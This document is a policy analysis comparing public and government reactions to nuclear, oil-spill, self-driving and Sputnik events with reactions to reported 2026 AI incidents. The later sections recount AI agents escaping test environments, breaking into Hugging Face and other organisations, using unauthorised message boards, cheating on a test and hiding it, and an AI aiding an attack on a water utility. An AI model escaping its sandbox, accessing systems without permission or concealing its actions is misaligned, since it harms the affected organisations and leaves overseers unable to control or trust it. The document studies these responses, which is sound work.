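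The sociologist Eugene Rosa writes in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001) that a large majority of Americans supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, that the public became ambivalent after it, and that Chernobyl turned this ambivalence into lasting opposition. In March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour.

But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* reports that Rosa himself interpreted the trend differently, saying that much of the growth in opposition during the early 1980s coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe and that Chernobyl had little effect. A single national trend line cannot show which interpretation is right, because it includes no comparison group unexposed to the accident or the arms race. Opinion fairly clearly shifted after 1979, but it is much less clear how much of the shift Three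 Mile Island caused.

In a 1999 poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, half of Americans thought a serious accident was likely at an American nuclear plant, the same share as ten years earlier. This was despite 60% believing that the plants had become safer.

The accident changed policy, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. American regulators stopped issuing licences for a time and tightened their rules, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. No American company ordered a new reactor for decades afterwards, but the last order of that era came in 1978, the year before the accident.

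### Chernobyl and the question of whether it could happen here

In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Verplanken had surveyed his Dutch panel two months earlier, and he surveyed them again one month after the accident, after six months, and at the end of 1987.

The attitudes of Verplanken's panel to nuclear energy became more negative after Chernobyl, partly recovered within six months, and then became more negative than ever. If Verplanken had stopped after six months, he would have concluded that the effect was wearing off. The later decline may not have been an effect of Chernobyl, since a panel cannot rule out other causes over a year and a half, but it shows that an early recovery in opinion may not last.

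Verplanken also asked the panel about the chance of a catastrophic accident at a Dutch plant. Their estimates rose a lot after Chernobyl and kept rising until the end of the study. This is the clearest evidence in the nuclear research that people treat an accident in one place as information about the chance of a worse one elsewhere.

Opposition to nuclear power rose by more than 30% in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia immediately after Chernobyl, by 12% to 18% in countries such as Britain and France, and hardly at all in the United States, according to figures from Ortwin Renn cited in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2013). One proposed explanation is that Americans thought an accident at a Soviet reactor had nothing to do with their own. That view was partly justified, because the Soviet design had dangerous features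 that American reactors lacked.

Policy diverged too. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990. France, which got most of its electricity from nuclear plants, kept building them.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Several melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

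Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed 790 people in Switzerland five months before the Fukushima accident and again just after it. Acceptance of nuclear power fell, and so did trust in the people responsible for it. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, report on 463 people who also answered a third survey in October 2011. The average change was moderate, and people who had favoured nuclear power more than others did before the accident mostly still did afterwards. Yet the Swiss government decided within months to phase out nuclear power, and it might have done so even if opinion had changed less.

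Huang and colleagues found a much larger change in Lianyungang, a Chinese city near the Tianwan nuclear plant and almost 2,000 km from Fukushima. They surveyed 300 residents in August 2008 and 368 different residents about three weeks after the accident. The survey scores run from 1 to 5.

| Average score | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 2.82 | 4.62 |
| Perceived benefit | 3.27 | 2.50 |
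| Trust in government and nuclear companies | 3.15 | 2.81 |
| Acceptance of nuclear power | 3.34 | 2.65 |

Acceptance fell by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and opposition to a plant in their own city rose by 41 percentage points. Acceptance fell more among people who lived within 20 km of Tianwan than among those farther away, as one would expect if they were asking whether the same thing could happen to them.

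The fall in perceived benefits is a little surprising, because a meltdown in Japan does not reduce the electricity that a Chinese plant produces. People may have been reporting their overall feeling about nuclear power instead of judging each quality separately. Similarly, people polled after an AI incident might rate AI as less useful, even if none of them had found it less useful in their own experience.

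The two samples were two and a half years apart, so other events could have contributed, and a survey taken three weeks after a disaster measures opinion when people are most alarmed. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China*, a later study of the same area, found that attitudes had partly recovered after three years, but residents still objected to plants in their own city more than they had before Fukushima. China's government suspended applications for new plants after the accident but later resumed approving them.

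#### Why countries reacted differently

The largest comparison uses a poll that WIN-Gallup International took in 47 countries within a month of the Fukushima accident. Respondents gave their current view of nuclear energy and the view they recalled holding before the earthquake. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed 23,331 answers from 41 of the countries. Support fell from 51% to 46.5% on average, but it fell by 14 points in China and 19 in Iraq, and did not fall in Spain.

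The evidence that distance from Japan explains why support for nuclear power fell more in some countries than in others is poor. An earlier analysis of the same poll, by Kim and colleagues, had found that support fell more in countries farther from Fukushima. Latré and colleagues used a statistical model better suited to people grouped within countries and found that support fell more in nearer countries, but this result disappeared when they left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. They also found that support fell more in countries that were building reactors, but that result depended on China and Russia. Neither press freedom nor a country's reliance on nuclear power clearly explained the differences.

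Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, used polls from before and after the accident instead of relying on people's memories. They argue that a country's response depends on its history of debate about nuclear power. Among the 11 countries with enough data, support tended to fall most after Fukushima where it had fallen most after Chernobyl, with a correlation of 0.84. But Italy reacted most strongly to both accidents, and one extreme case among only 11 can account for much of a correlation. Bauer and colleagues found almost no correlation between reactions to Three Mile Island and to Chernobyl.

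They also think that people in the WIN-Gallup poll overestimated how much their views had changed. Their own figures seem to point the other way. They estimate that, among people with an opinion, the share who favoured nuclear power fell by about 9 points on average, twice the fall that Latré and colleagues found using people's memories of their earlier views. But the two studies cover different countries and questions, so the comparison does not show whether people overestimated or underestimated the change.

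A more promising explanation is what people blamed. Poortinga (2014) distinguishes between blaming the technology and blaming specific conditions. Someone who blames the Fukushima accident on the tsunami need not worry about a reactor in a country without tsunamis. Bauer and colleagues describe a belief in Finland that Finnish technology differs from Japanese technology, which helped Finns treat the accident as somebody else's problem. Latré and colleagues cite research showing that many newspaper articles in Germany and Belgium discussed what Fukushima meant for domestic plants, while British newspapers did this less. Opinion in Britain changed little. But editors may have been responding to their readers' existing worries, so the coverage could be a result of public opinion as well as a cause.

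Germany's policy changed the most. In October 2010 its government had postponed the closure of the country's reactors, reversing an earlier government's phase-out. After Fukushima it shut the oldest reactors almost at once and restored the phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023. Germany could act so quickly because it already had a phase-out policy to return to, as Kingdon's theory would predict. British governments of both main parties wanted new reactors and continued to pursue them after Fukushima.

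### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for almost three months.

In February 2010, two months before the Deepwater Horizon spill, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they favoured more offshore drilling. Support fell to 44% in June, while the oil was still flowing, then recovered to 57% by March 2011 and 65% a year later. Within two years, the largest offshore spill in American history no longer had a visible effect on this measure. Petrol prices rose over the same period, which probably helped support recover.

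Bradford Bishop's *Context and Place Effects in Environmental Public Opinion* compares opinion across places, using a panel surveyed 12 times between 2008 and 2010. Several of those surveys came before the spill, so Bishop could check whether opinion was already changing, which is impossible with only one earlier survey. According to Latré and colleagues, changes in opinion were more favourable to drilling in areas that depended on the oil industry than in other areas. Bishop interprets this as self-interest. People in oil-dependent areas may have worried less about another spill than about the government's response, which included a halt to deep-water drilling from May to October.

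His result is the opposite of the one from Lianyungang, where opposition to a nuclear plant grew most among the people living nearest to it. Living near a hazard can mean exposure to its danger, access to its jobs, or both, so researchers who use distance to measure fear will misjudge it if they don't account for the jobs.

The spill did more lasting damage to BP than to offshore drilling. BP paid tens of billions of dollars in fines and compensation, and its chief executive lost his job. The federal government broke up the agency that had regulated offshore drilling, partly because it also collected money from the industry, and later tightened the rules on preventing blowouts. But companies soon resumed drilling in deep water. Polls about drilling in general do not show whether people expected a worse spill.

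### Self-driving cars

Accidents with self-driving cars are the closest of these cases to AI incidents, because software that learns from data controls the car. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver, but federal investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture.

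The American motoring organisation AAA surveyed about 1,000 adults in late 2017, and 63% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. That share rose to 73% in April 2018 and was still 71% in January 2019, so the rise lasted longer than the drop in support for offshore drilling.

The Tempe crash may not have caused the whole rise. Five days later, a Tesla using its driver-assistance system crashed in California, killing its driver, and the effects of the two accidents cannot be separated in the polls. The figure had also been 78% at the start of 2017, before either crash, and it fell by 15 points within a year without any accident to explain the change, so part of the later rise may have been ordinary variation.

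Drivers' fear of self-driving cars barely changed after a later accident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. In AAA's surveys, 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars nine months before the accident and 66% three months after it. The largest recent increase, from 55% to 68%, was recorded in the earlier of these two surveys.

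Officials mostly punished the company or driver involved. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death but let other companies continue, and Waymo began selling rides near Phoenix that December. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles, but did not suspend Waymo's. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024. The main national change was a 2021 rule requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

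Competitors had good reason to discourage people from generalising from one company's crash to all self-driving cars. Soon after the Tempe crash, Waymo's chief executive said he was confident his company's cars could have handled the situation. Longoni and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a claim can stop people from generalising, at least if they believe the systems are unrelated.

A worse self-driving accident would be one with more victims. Few people think a fault in a car could lead to a permanent loss of human control, and AAA asked only whether people would be afraid to ride. The self-driving cases can therefore help predict whether people will generalise from one AI company to others, but they provide almost no evidence about fear of more capable AI.

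### Sputnik: alarm that led to a race

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The launch succeeded and harmed nobody, but it frightened Americans because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

Public attention to satellites rose sharply. University of Michigan surveys found that about half of American adults had heard nothing about satellites in the spring of 1957, and that fewer than one in ten had still heard nothing a year later. But Donald Michael, a social scientist who reviewed the polls in 1960, thought that ordinary people had been much calmer than politicians and journalists claimed.

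The federal government still reacted strongly. Within a year of Sputnik's launch it had created NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into science, mathematics and language teaching. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had more than tripled. Supporters of federal education funding had been trying to pass a law for years, and after Sputnik they could argue for it on grounds of national defence.

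The alarm also encouraged the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and the United States expanded its missile forces, but by the early 1960s it was clear that the Americans were ahead.

Sputnik led to a race because the Soviet Union had the dangerous technology. After Three Mile Island, Americans could make themselves safer by restricting their own reactors, but building fewer rockets would not have protected them from Soviet ones unless the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. In January 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that both countries use space only for peaceful purposes. A treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit followed in 1967, after a decade of competition.

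The July break-in could support either reaction. An American company had lost control of its own agents, which is a reason for restraint, but a general might still want agents like them. The second reaction would probably have been much stronger if a Chinese company's agents had done the same things.

### What carries over to AI

Judging by these cases, part of the immediate reaction to an AI incident will probably fade. About half of the shift after Three Mile Island disappeared within nine months, and support for offshore drilling recovered completely within two years. A poll taken a few weeks after an incident is therefore likely to overstate the lasting change. But opinion in the Dutch panel became more negative again after its first recovery, so researchers should keep asking the same questions for at least a year or two.

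Whom people blame should matter for AI, as it did for other technologies. Many people did not generalise from a Soviet reactor, a Japanese tsunami or a badly run Uber test because they had a reason to think their own case was different. AI companies can offer the public a similar reason by blaming a competitor's carelessness. That explanation will be less convincing if several companies have similar incidents, or if investigators trace the behaviour to a training method that all of them use.

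Self-interest will probably affect reactions to AI incidents too. Someone whose job or savings depend on an AI company may react to an incident as people in oil towns did to Deepwater Horizon, and become more worried about regulation than about AI. A change in public opinion will not reliably predict a change in policy. The Swiss government began to abandon nuclear power after a moderate change in opinion, while the Chinese government resumed building nuclear plants after a large change among people living near one.

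Living near a reactor has no obvious equivalent for AI incidents, because an AI agent can attack a company on another continent. Researchers will need another way to form a comparison group. They could compare Hugging Face's users with other programmers, for example, though both groups will probably have read the same news.

People had also been arguing about nuclear power for decades before Fukushima, and many associated it with nuclear weapons. The Swiss panel's stable attitudes may partly reflect that history. People have had less time to form opinions about AI, so a single incident might change their views more, but good news might change them back just as easily.

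A nuclear reactor runs for decades, so an accident in one is still relevant to its neighbours many years later, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. After an incident, a company can truthfully say that it no longer uses the model responsible, and a critic can reply that the new one is more capable.

The most important difference is in what people feared. Opponents of nuclear power had warned about meltdowns, so Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were all instances of the feared harm, though of very different sizes. When Verplanken's panel raised their estimates of the risk of a catastrophe at a Dutch plant, they were expecting the same kind of event in the same kind of machine. The equivalent after the July 2026 break-in would be to expect more break-ins by AI agents. That break-in was not a catastrophe caused by AGI, so people who go on to fear such a catastrophe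 also have to accept the claim about more capable systems, a step that respondents in the polls about reactors, oil rigs and cars did not have to take.

Sputnik did require a similar inference, since the satellite was harmless and the feared harm was a nuclear war. But that inference was simple, because the rocket that had carried the satellite could also carry a bomb. Getting from the July break-in to a permanent loss of human control takes many more steps.

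## How companies, reporters and officials interpreted the 2026 incidents

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed a law on AI models that escape their developers' control. Over the following months, companies, reporters and officials described that incident and several others in very different ways. Many of them used the incidents to argue for new policies, but it is much harder to tell whether the incidents changed their minds.

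### From July to December

- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted the company calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident".
- 23 July: Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported two new bills in the House of Representatives. One would let federal officials shut down dangerous AI models, and the other would require independent security audits.
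- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
- 3 August: The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter from fifteen state attorneys general, who told it to preserve its records and stop tests of this kind.
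- 4 August: The UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice dealt with real outside accounts and services without permission during its own tests. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, raised this in a letter to OpenAI.
- 26 August: OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the July break-in.
- 3 September: OpenAI launched a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra. The same day, Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that Senator Sanders wanted to outlaw AI that surpasses human intelligence.
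- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was leaving Anthropic because both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety.
- 9–10 September: Three senators sent OpenAI separate demands for information. By then Anthropic and Meta had both reported breaches by their agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.
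- 12 September: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- 23 September: Sanders and Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence.
- Late September: OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models.
- 29 September: President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The same day, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI.
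- 30 September: A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents.
- 16 October: Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft AI safety bill.
- 16 November: California sued OpenAI.
- 30 November: Amodei and OpenAI published separate proposals for limiting AI development, within hours of each other.
- December: Sanders said he would bring his bill back in January.

The public learned of the incidents in this order, but some of the behaviour was much older. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards since May. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that related incidents had been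 "happening for a while" inside the company. Some of OpenAI's staff therefore already knew about the problem when it became public in July.

### Four descriptions of the incidents

The term "misconfiguration" attributes the fault to how people set up a test. It explains how Anthropic's models could reach real organisations, but not why the models broke into them. By August, at least two companies had run tests that their models escaped, so the word was starting to describe an industry-wide problem.

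Calling the incident a "security failure" also blames people, but more harshly. The Iowa Attorney General's Office and its co-signatories accused OpenAI of never checking that its test environment was isolated, and of learning about the escape only after Hugging Face had detected it. They called the models OpenAI's "products". This description suits lawyers, because consumer-protection and computer-access laws already apply to companies. LASST sued under California's computer-access law and asked for a court order, rather than money, to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, J.B. Branch (2026) called the break-in a "foreseeable governance failure" and extended the criticism to every company that sets its own safety rules.

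Reporters preferred the word "rogue". Reuters wrote that one of OpenAI's systems had gone rogue, and Forlini (2026) used the word in her headline, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The word attributes the cause to the agents, so readers may draw conclusions about AI in general, as Longoni and colleagues' participants did more readily when an algorithm failed than when a brand did. Philipp Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, objects that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI", and wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. His objection is reasonable if "rogue" suggests hostility to humans, but the word can also mean acting outside permitted limits, which the agents did.

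The most worrying description is "early sign of lost control". At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said AI companies might fully automate AI research within two years (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He thinks models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. When a senator asked how far AI was from communicating in ways humans could not clearly interpret, he answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in language they could not fully understand.

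OpenAI partly accepted this description. Its spokesperson called the break-in a warning about the risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). This conflicted with the company's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario". But Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI was also campaigning for mandatory national rules. An industry-wide danger is a better argument for such rules than one company's mistakes.

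### Ten statements compared

People often combined these descriptions. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, called OpenAI "reckless" and its agents "rogue". The table gives ten statements, chosen for their variety, so it does not show how common each view was.

| Source | Cause named | Systems it was extended to | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misaligned actions by models under reduced safeguards | Increasingly capable AI | Better security and alignment, and later national rules |
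| METR | Agents trying to cheat on a test and hide it | Left open, because its review covered one incident | Independent investigations of root causes |
| Reuters | An agent that escaped a test and exploited flaws | Models from other leading developers | None of its own |
| Iowa Attorney General's Office and 14 other states | OpenAI's failure to isolate the test | OpenAI's products | Stop such tests until OpenAI can run them safely |
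| Branch | OpenAI's engineering and policy choices | Systems from all frontier AI companies | Legally enforceable standards |
| Representative Ted Lieu | A model that escaped its guardrails | Any advanced model that takes risky actions its developer did not intend | Federal power to shut models down |
| Blumenthal | Agents evading safeguards, and too little outside scrutiny | GPT-6 Astra | Mandatory independent audits |
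| Hawley | OpenAI's decision to continue testing rogue agents | Other AI models, including more capable ones | Liability for damage |
| Hobbhahn | Models that scheme against their overseers | Frontier AI, including future automated researchers | Testing and monitoring throughout development |
| Casar | Improper sandboxing and poor security | AI too powerful for humans to control | A ban on superintelligence |

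People who blamed the incident on similar causes could still want very different remedies. Casar and the attorneys general blamed much the same mistakes, but the attorneys general wanted OpenAI to stop one kind of test, while Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, which does not exist yet. His diagnosis and his remedy are consistent if he already believed that superintelligence would be uncontrollable and saw the break-in as proof that companies cannot control even the AI they have now. In that case, his argument for the ban depends mostly on the earlier belief.

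Attribution matters in the disagreement over testing. The attorneys general wanted the test stopped because they saw it as the source of the danger, while Hobbhahn wanted more testing because he thought the danger came from the models. If he is right, a company that stops running dangerous tests will still have the same models but know less about them. A reasonable compromise would be to allow the tests only in an environment that an outside inspector has checked.

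Some witnesses focused on people who use AI as a weapon. At the hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system pointed the attacker towards the utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was mostly making known kinds of attack faster and easier. He asked for better information-sharing and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack, neither of which depends on a theory of AGI.

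### Would the remedies have helped in July?

Several of the proposals would have done little about the July break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act, the shutdown bill proposed on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". But OpenAI did not notice for days that its agents had escaped, so nobody would have known to intervene. Senator Mark Warner wanted companies to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before releasing them to the public. Most of the July agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so the company would not yet have had to submit it.

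Anthropic's draft bill has a similar gap. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The July break-in caused far less harm than that. A regulator could still have argued that the same agents might do far worse next time, but would have had to show that the risk was imminent.

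Liability would have applied more easily. Hawley summarised his proposal as "if you break it, you pay for it". This might make companies more careful, although the bill for July would have been small for a company of OpenAI's size. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent, which is a problem when nobody intended the crime. He suggested strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness or intent, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Since the July agents injured nobody, strict liability would cover the break-in only if a court considered Hugging Face critical infrastructure.

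Amodei's proposals of 30 November fit the July attack better, because they cover models that a company trains and uses internally. They would also give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, who could have spotted the message boards weeks before the attack. But some OpenAI staff spotted a board in June, so the evaluators would also have needed the authority to stop the test.

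### Washington's response

The bill from Sanders and Casar relies more directly on AGI-level risk than the other proposals in Congress. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes it as still in committee.

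Trump resisted calls for stricter oversight. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he played down the wider fears about AI and argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. The accord he signed with the companies on 29 September asks them to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and create a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its voluntary promises.

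Senators at the hearing also argued about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. Amodei uses the rivalry to argue for caution. He thinks blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China would preserve the American lead and give companies time to be careful. As with Sputnik, people can cite the same rival as a reason to speed up or, if the lead is large enough, to slow down.

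By the end of November, the companies' proposals addressed much more than the mistakes that let the July agents out. Amodei suggested that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

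OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, starting with the ability to monitor a model reliably. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI published. The company did not specify how the limits would be enforced.

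These ideas met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, and Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. But Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), so bills that stalled in 2026 may do better in 2027.

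### Actions that cited an incident and actions that followed one

Many events after July were not necessarily results of the break-in. The table sorts these events by how closely the people responsible for each one connected it to an incident.

| Connection to an incident | Actions |
|---|---|
| People gave an incident as a reason | The attorneys general's letter; the senators' demands for information; the lawsuits by LASST and California |
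| People had proposed it earlier, then used an incident to support it | Warner's plan for government testing; Blumenthal's mandatory audits |
| People had proposed it earlier, and describe it as a continuation of that work | Anthropic's draft bill |
| It followed the incidents, but also had other likely causes | The Sanders–Casar bill; Amodei's September essay; the White House accord |
| It followed the incidents, and the company denied a connection | Anthropic's delay in training its next model |

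Warner proposed government testing before OpenAI revealed its role in the break-in, then said the incident was "precisely why" the country needed such tests. Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced their bill on AI evaluations in September 2025. Anthropic said it had been promoting the ideas in its draft since June. Kingdon's theory predicts that advocates will attach existing proposals to new problems, though he was explaining what governments adopt, and Congress had not passed any of these measures. A politician who cites an incident finds it useful as an argument, but it may not have changed the politician's mind.

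In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no security incident was behind the decision, though an outsider who knew that the company's agents had broken into three organisations could easily assume otherwise. He might have had reasons to say so, but there is no better evidence that the break-ins caused the delay. The evidence connecting OpenAI's September pause to security problems is stronger, because TechCrunch linked it to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during training.

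Hawley said new evidence about the incident had prompted his six-page letter to OpenAI. He sent it the day after the Anthropic researcher Coxon announced his resignation, so he had probably started work on it earlier. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* nevertheless presents Hawley's inquiry as a response to Coxon's warning. Sanders first suggested a ban five days before Coxon's resignation, so the resignation cannot explain that suggestion.

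Dates are much less useful for establishing a cause. In the ten days from 3 September, OpenAI released a more powerful model, a researcher resigned, reporters described more misbehaviour by agents, and the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown. An election was also two months away. No account of these weeks can show what Congress would have done without the July break-in, because all of these things happened together and only once.

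Researchers can still look for evidence that would be surprising if the incidents had made no difference. For example, a bill that had been public for a year and gained most of its sponsors in the weeks after the break-in would be better evidence than a speech mentioning the break-in. Comparing incidents would also help. The attorneys general, Hawley, Blumenthal and Casar all addressed their letters to OpenAI about a break-in at one organisation, although Anthropic had reported breaking into more than one. Perhaps "misconfigured tests" sounded less alarming, or perhaps OpenAI's case was larger and became public first.

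### Deaths linked to chatbots

Deaths linked to chatbots, including those of teenagers in Florida and California reported in 2024 and 2025, led to a different kind of policy. Senator Bill Cassidy (2025) wrote to OpenAI that teenagers had killed themselves "after being influenced by AI platforms". The dispute is mostly about whether these products are safe for vulnerable users, and much less about whether humans can control AI.

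California passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users whom they know to be children that the chatbot is a machine. A state senator had introduced the bill that January, after the Florida death became widely known but before the Californian one. There is a fairly good case that the deaths contributed to the law, because its provisions address the harm and the Florida teenager's mother campaigned for it.

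California also passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, within weeks of the chatbot law. But SB 53 developed from a bill the governor had vetoed in September 2024, before most people had heard about the Florida case. So the chatbot deaths did not start California's attempt to regulate catastrophic risk, though they may have made legislators more willing to regulate AI companies in general.

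Hawley pursued OpenAI over both teen safety and the Hugging Face break-in, so his responses can be compared. In 2025, after parents testified to the Senate, he asked the company for documents on product design, safety research and incidents involving minors, according to Parameter's *US senator pressures OpenAI over teen safety risks in ChatGPT*. He and Blumenthal then introduced a bill to keep children away from AI companions. When he wrote to OpenAI about the 2026 break-in, he asked about agents evading control and cited warnings about extinction. The difference suggests that the kind of incident affected the policy he wanted, but AI models and public debate had also changed a lot in a year.

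A parent concerned about the deaths can also support age limits without expecting chatbots to become more dangerous as they improve. A more capable model might even be better at recognising a user in crisis. Incidents like these may therefore produce strong support for rules about children without making anyone more worried about AGI. Even so, a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled in Congress.

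### Attention among the public, the press and Congress

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Schiff studied whether public attention to AI leads to attention in Congress. He collected 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify messages about innovation, ethics or international competition.

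Schiff compared the groups week by week, using a statistical method that accounts for the tendency of one week's attention to resemble the last. The table shows how much one group's messages or articles rose above their weekly average when another group's rose by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Direction | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
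|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public to Congress | 22.4%* | 20.2%* | 13.1% | 3.7% |
| *New York Times* to Congress | 13.1%* | 18.0%* | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Congress to public | 2.4%* | 1.7%* | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Congress to *New York Times* | 8.5%* | 9.0%* | 6.1% | 1.2% |

Members of Congress wrote more about AI when the public did, but the public hardly responded to Congress. A second analysis, which included the public, Congress and the newspaper together and looked for delayed effects, had similar results. In it, public attention accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in attention from Congress. Congress and the newspaper each seemed to respond to the other's attention to AI.

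Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress when it discusses AI in general or the economy, but has no special influence over ethics. The conclusion about ethics is less certain because members of Congress wrote only about two messages a week on the subject, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, and 13% is not very far from 20%. The percentages may also be too high, because the article reports an average of 6.66 messages a week from Congress, but 1,477 messages over three years would average about 9.5 a week.

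People who tweet about #AI are not a representative sample of the public, and a senator's tweet does not mean a law will follow. The study also ended three years before ChatGPT and had no separate category for AI safety, although Schiff notes that the safety framing has since become more popular.

The study is hard to apply to 2026 mainly because an incident can attract everyone's attention at once. When OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, reporters, the public and members of Congress could all react within two days. Weekly figures would show their attention rising together even if none had influenced the others. Schiff gives focusing events as an example of an outside influence that his weekly comparisons leave out, and warns against treating the results as proof of cause.

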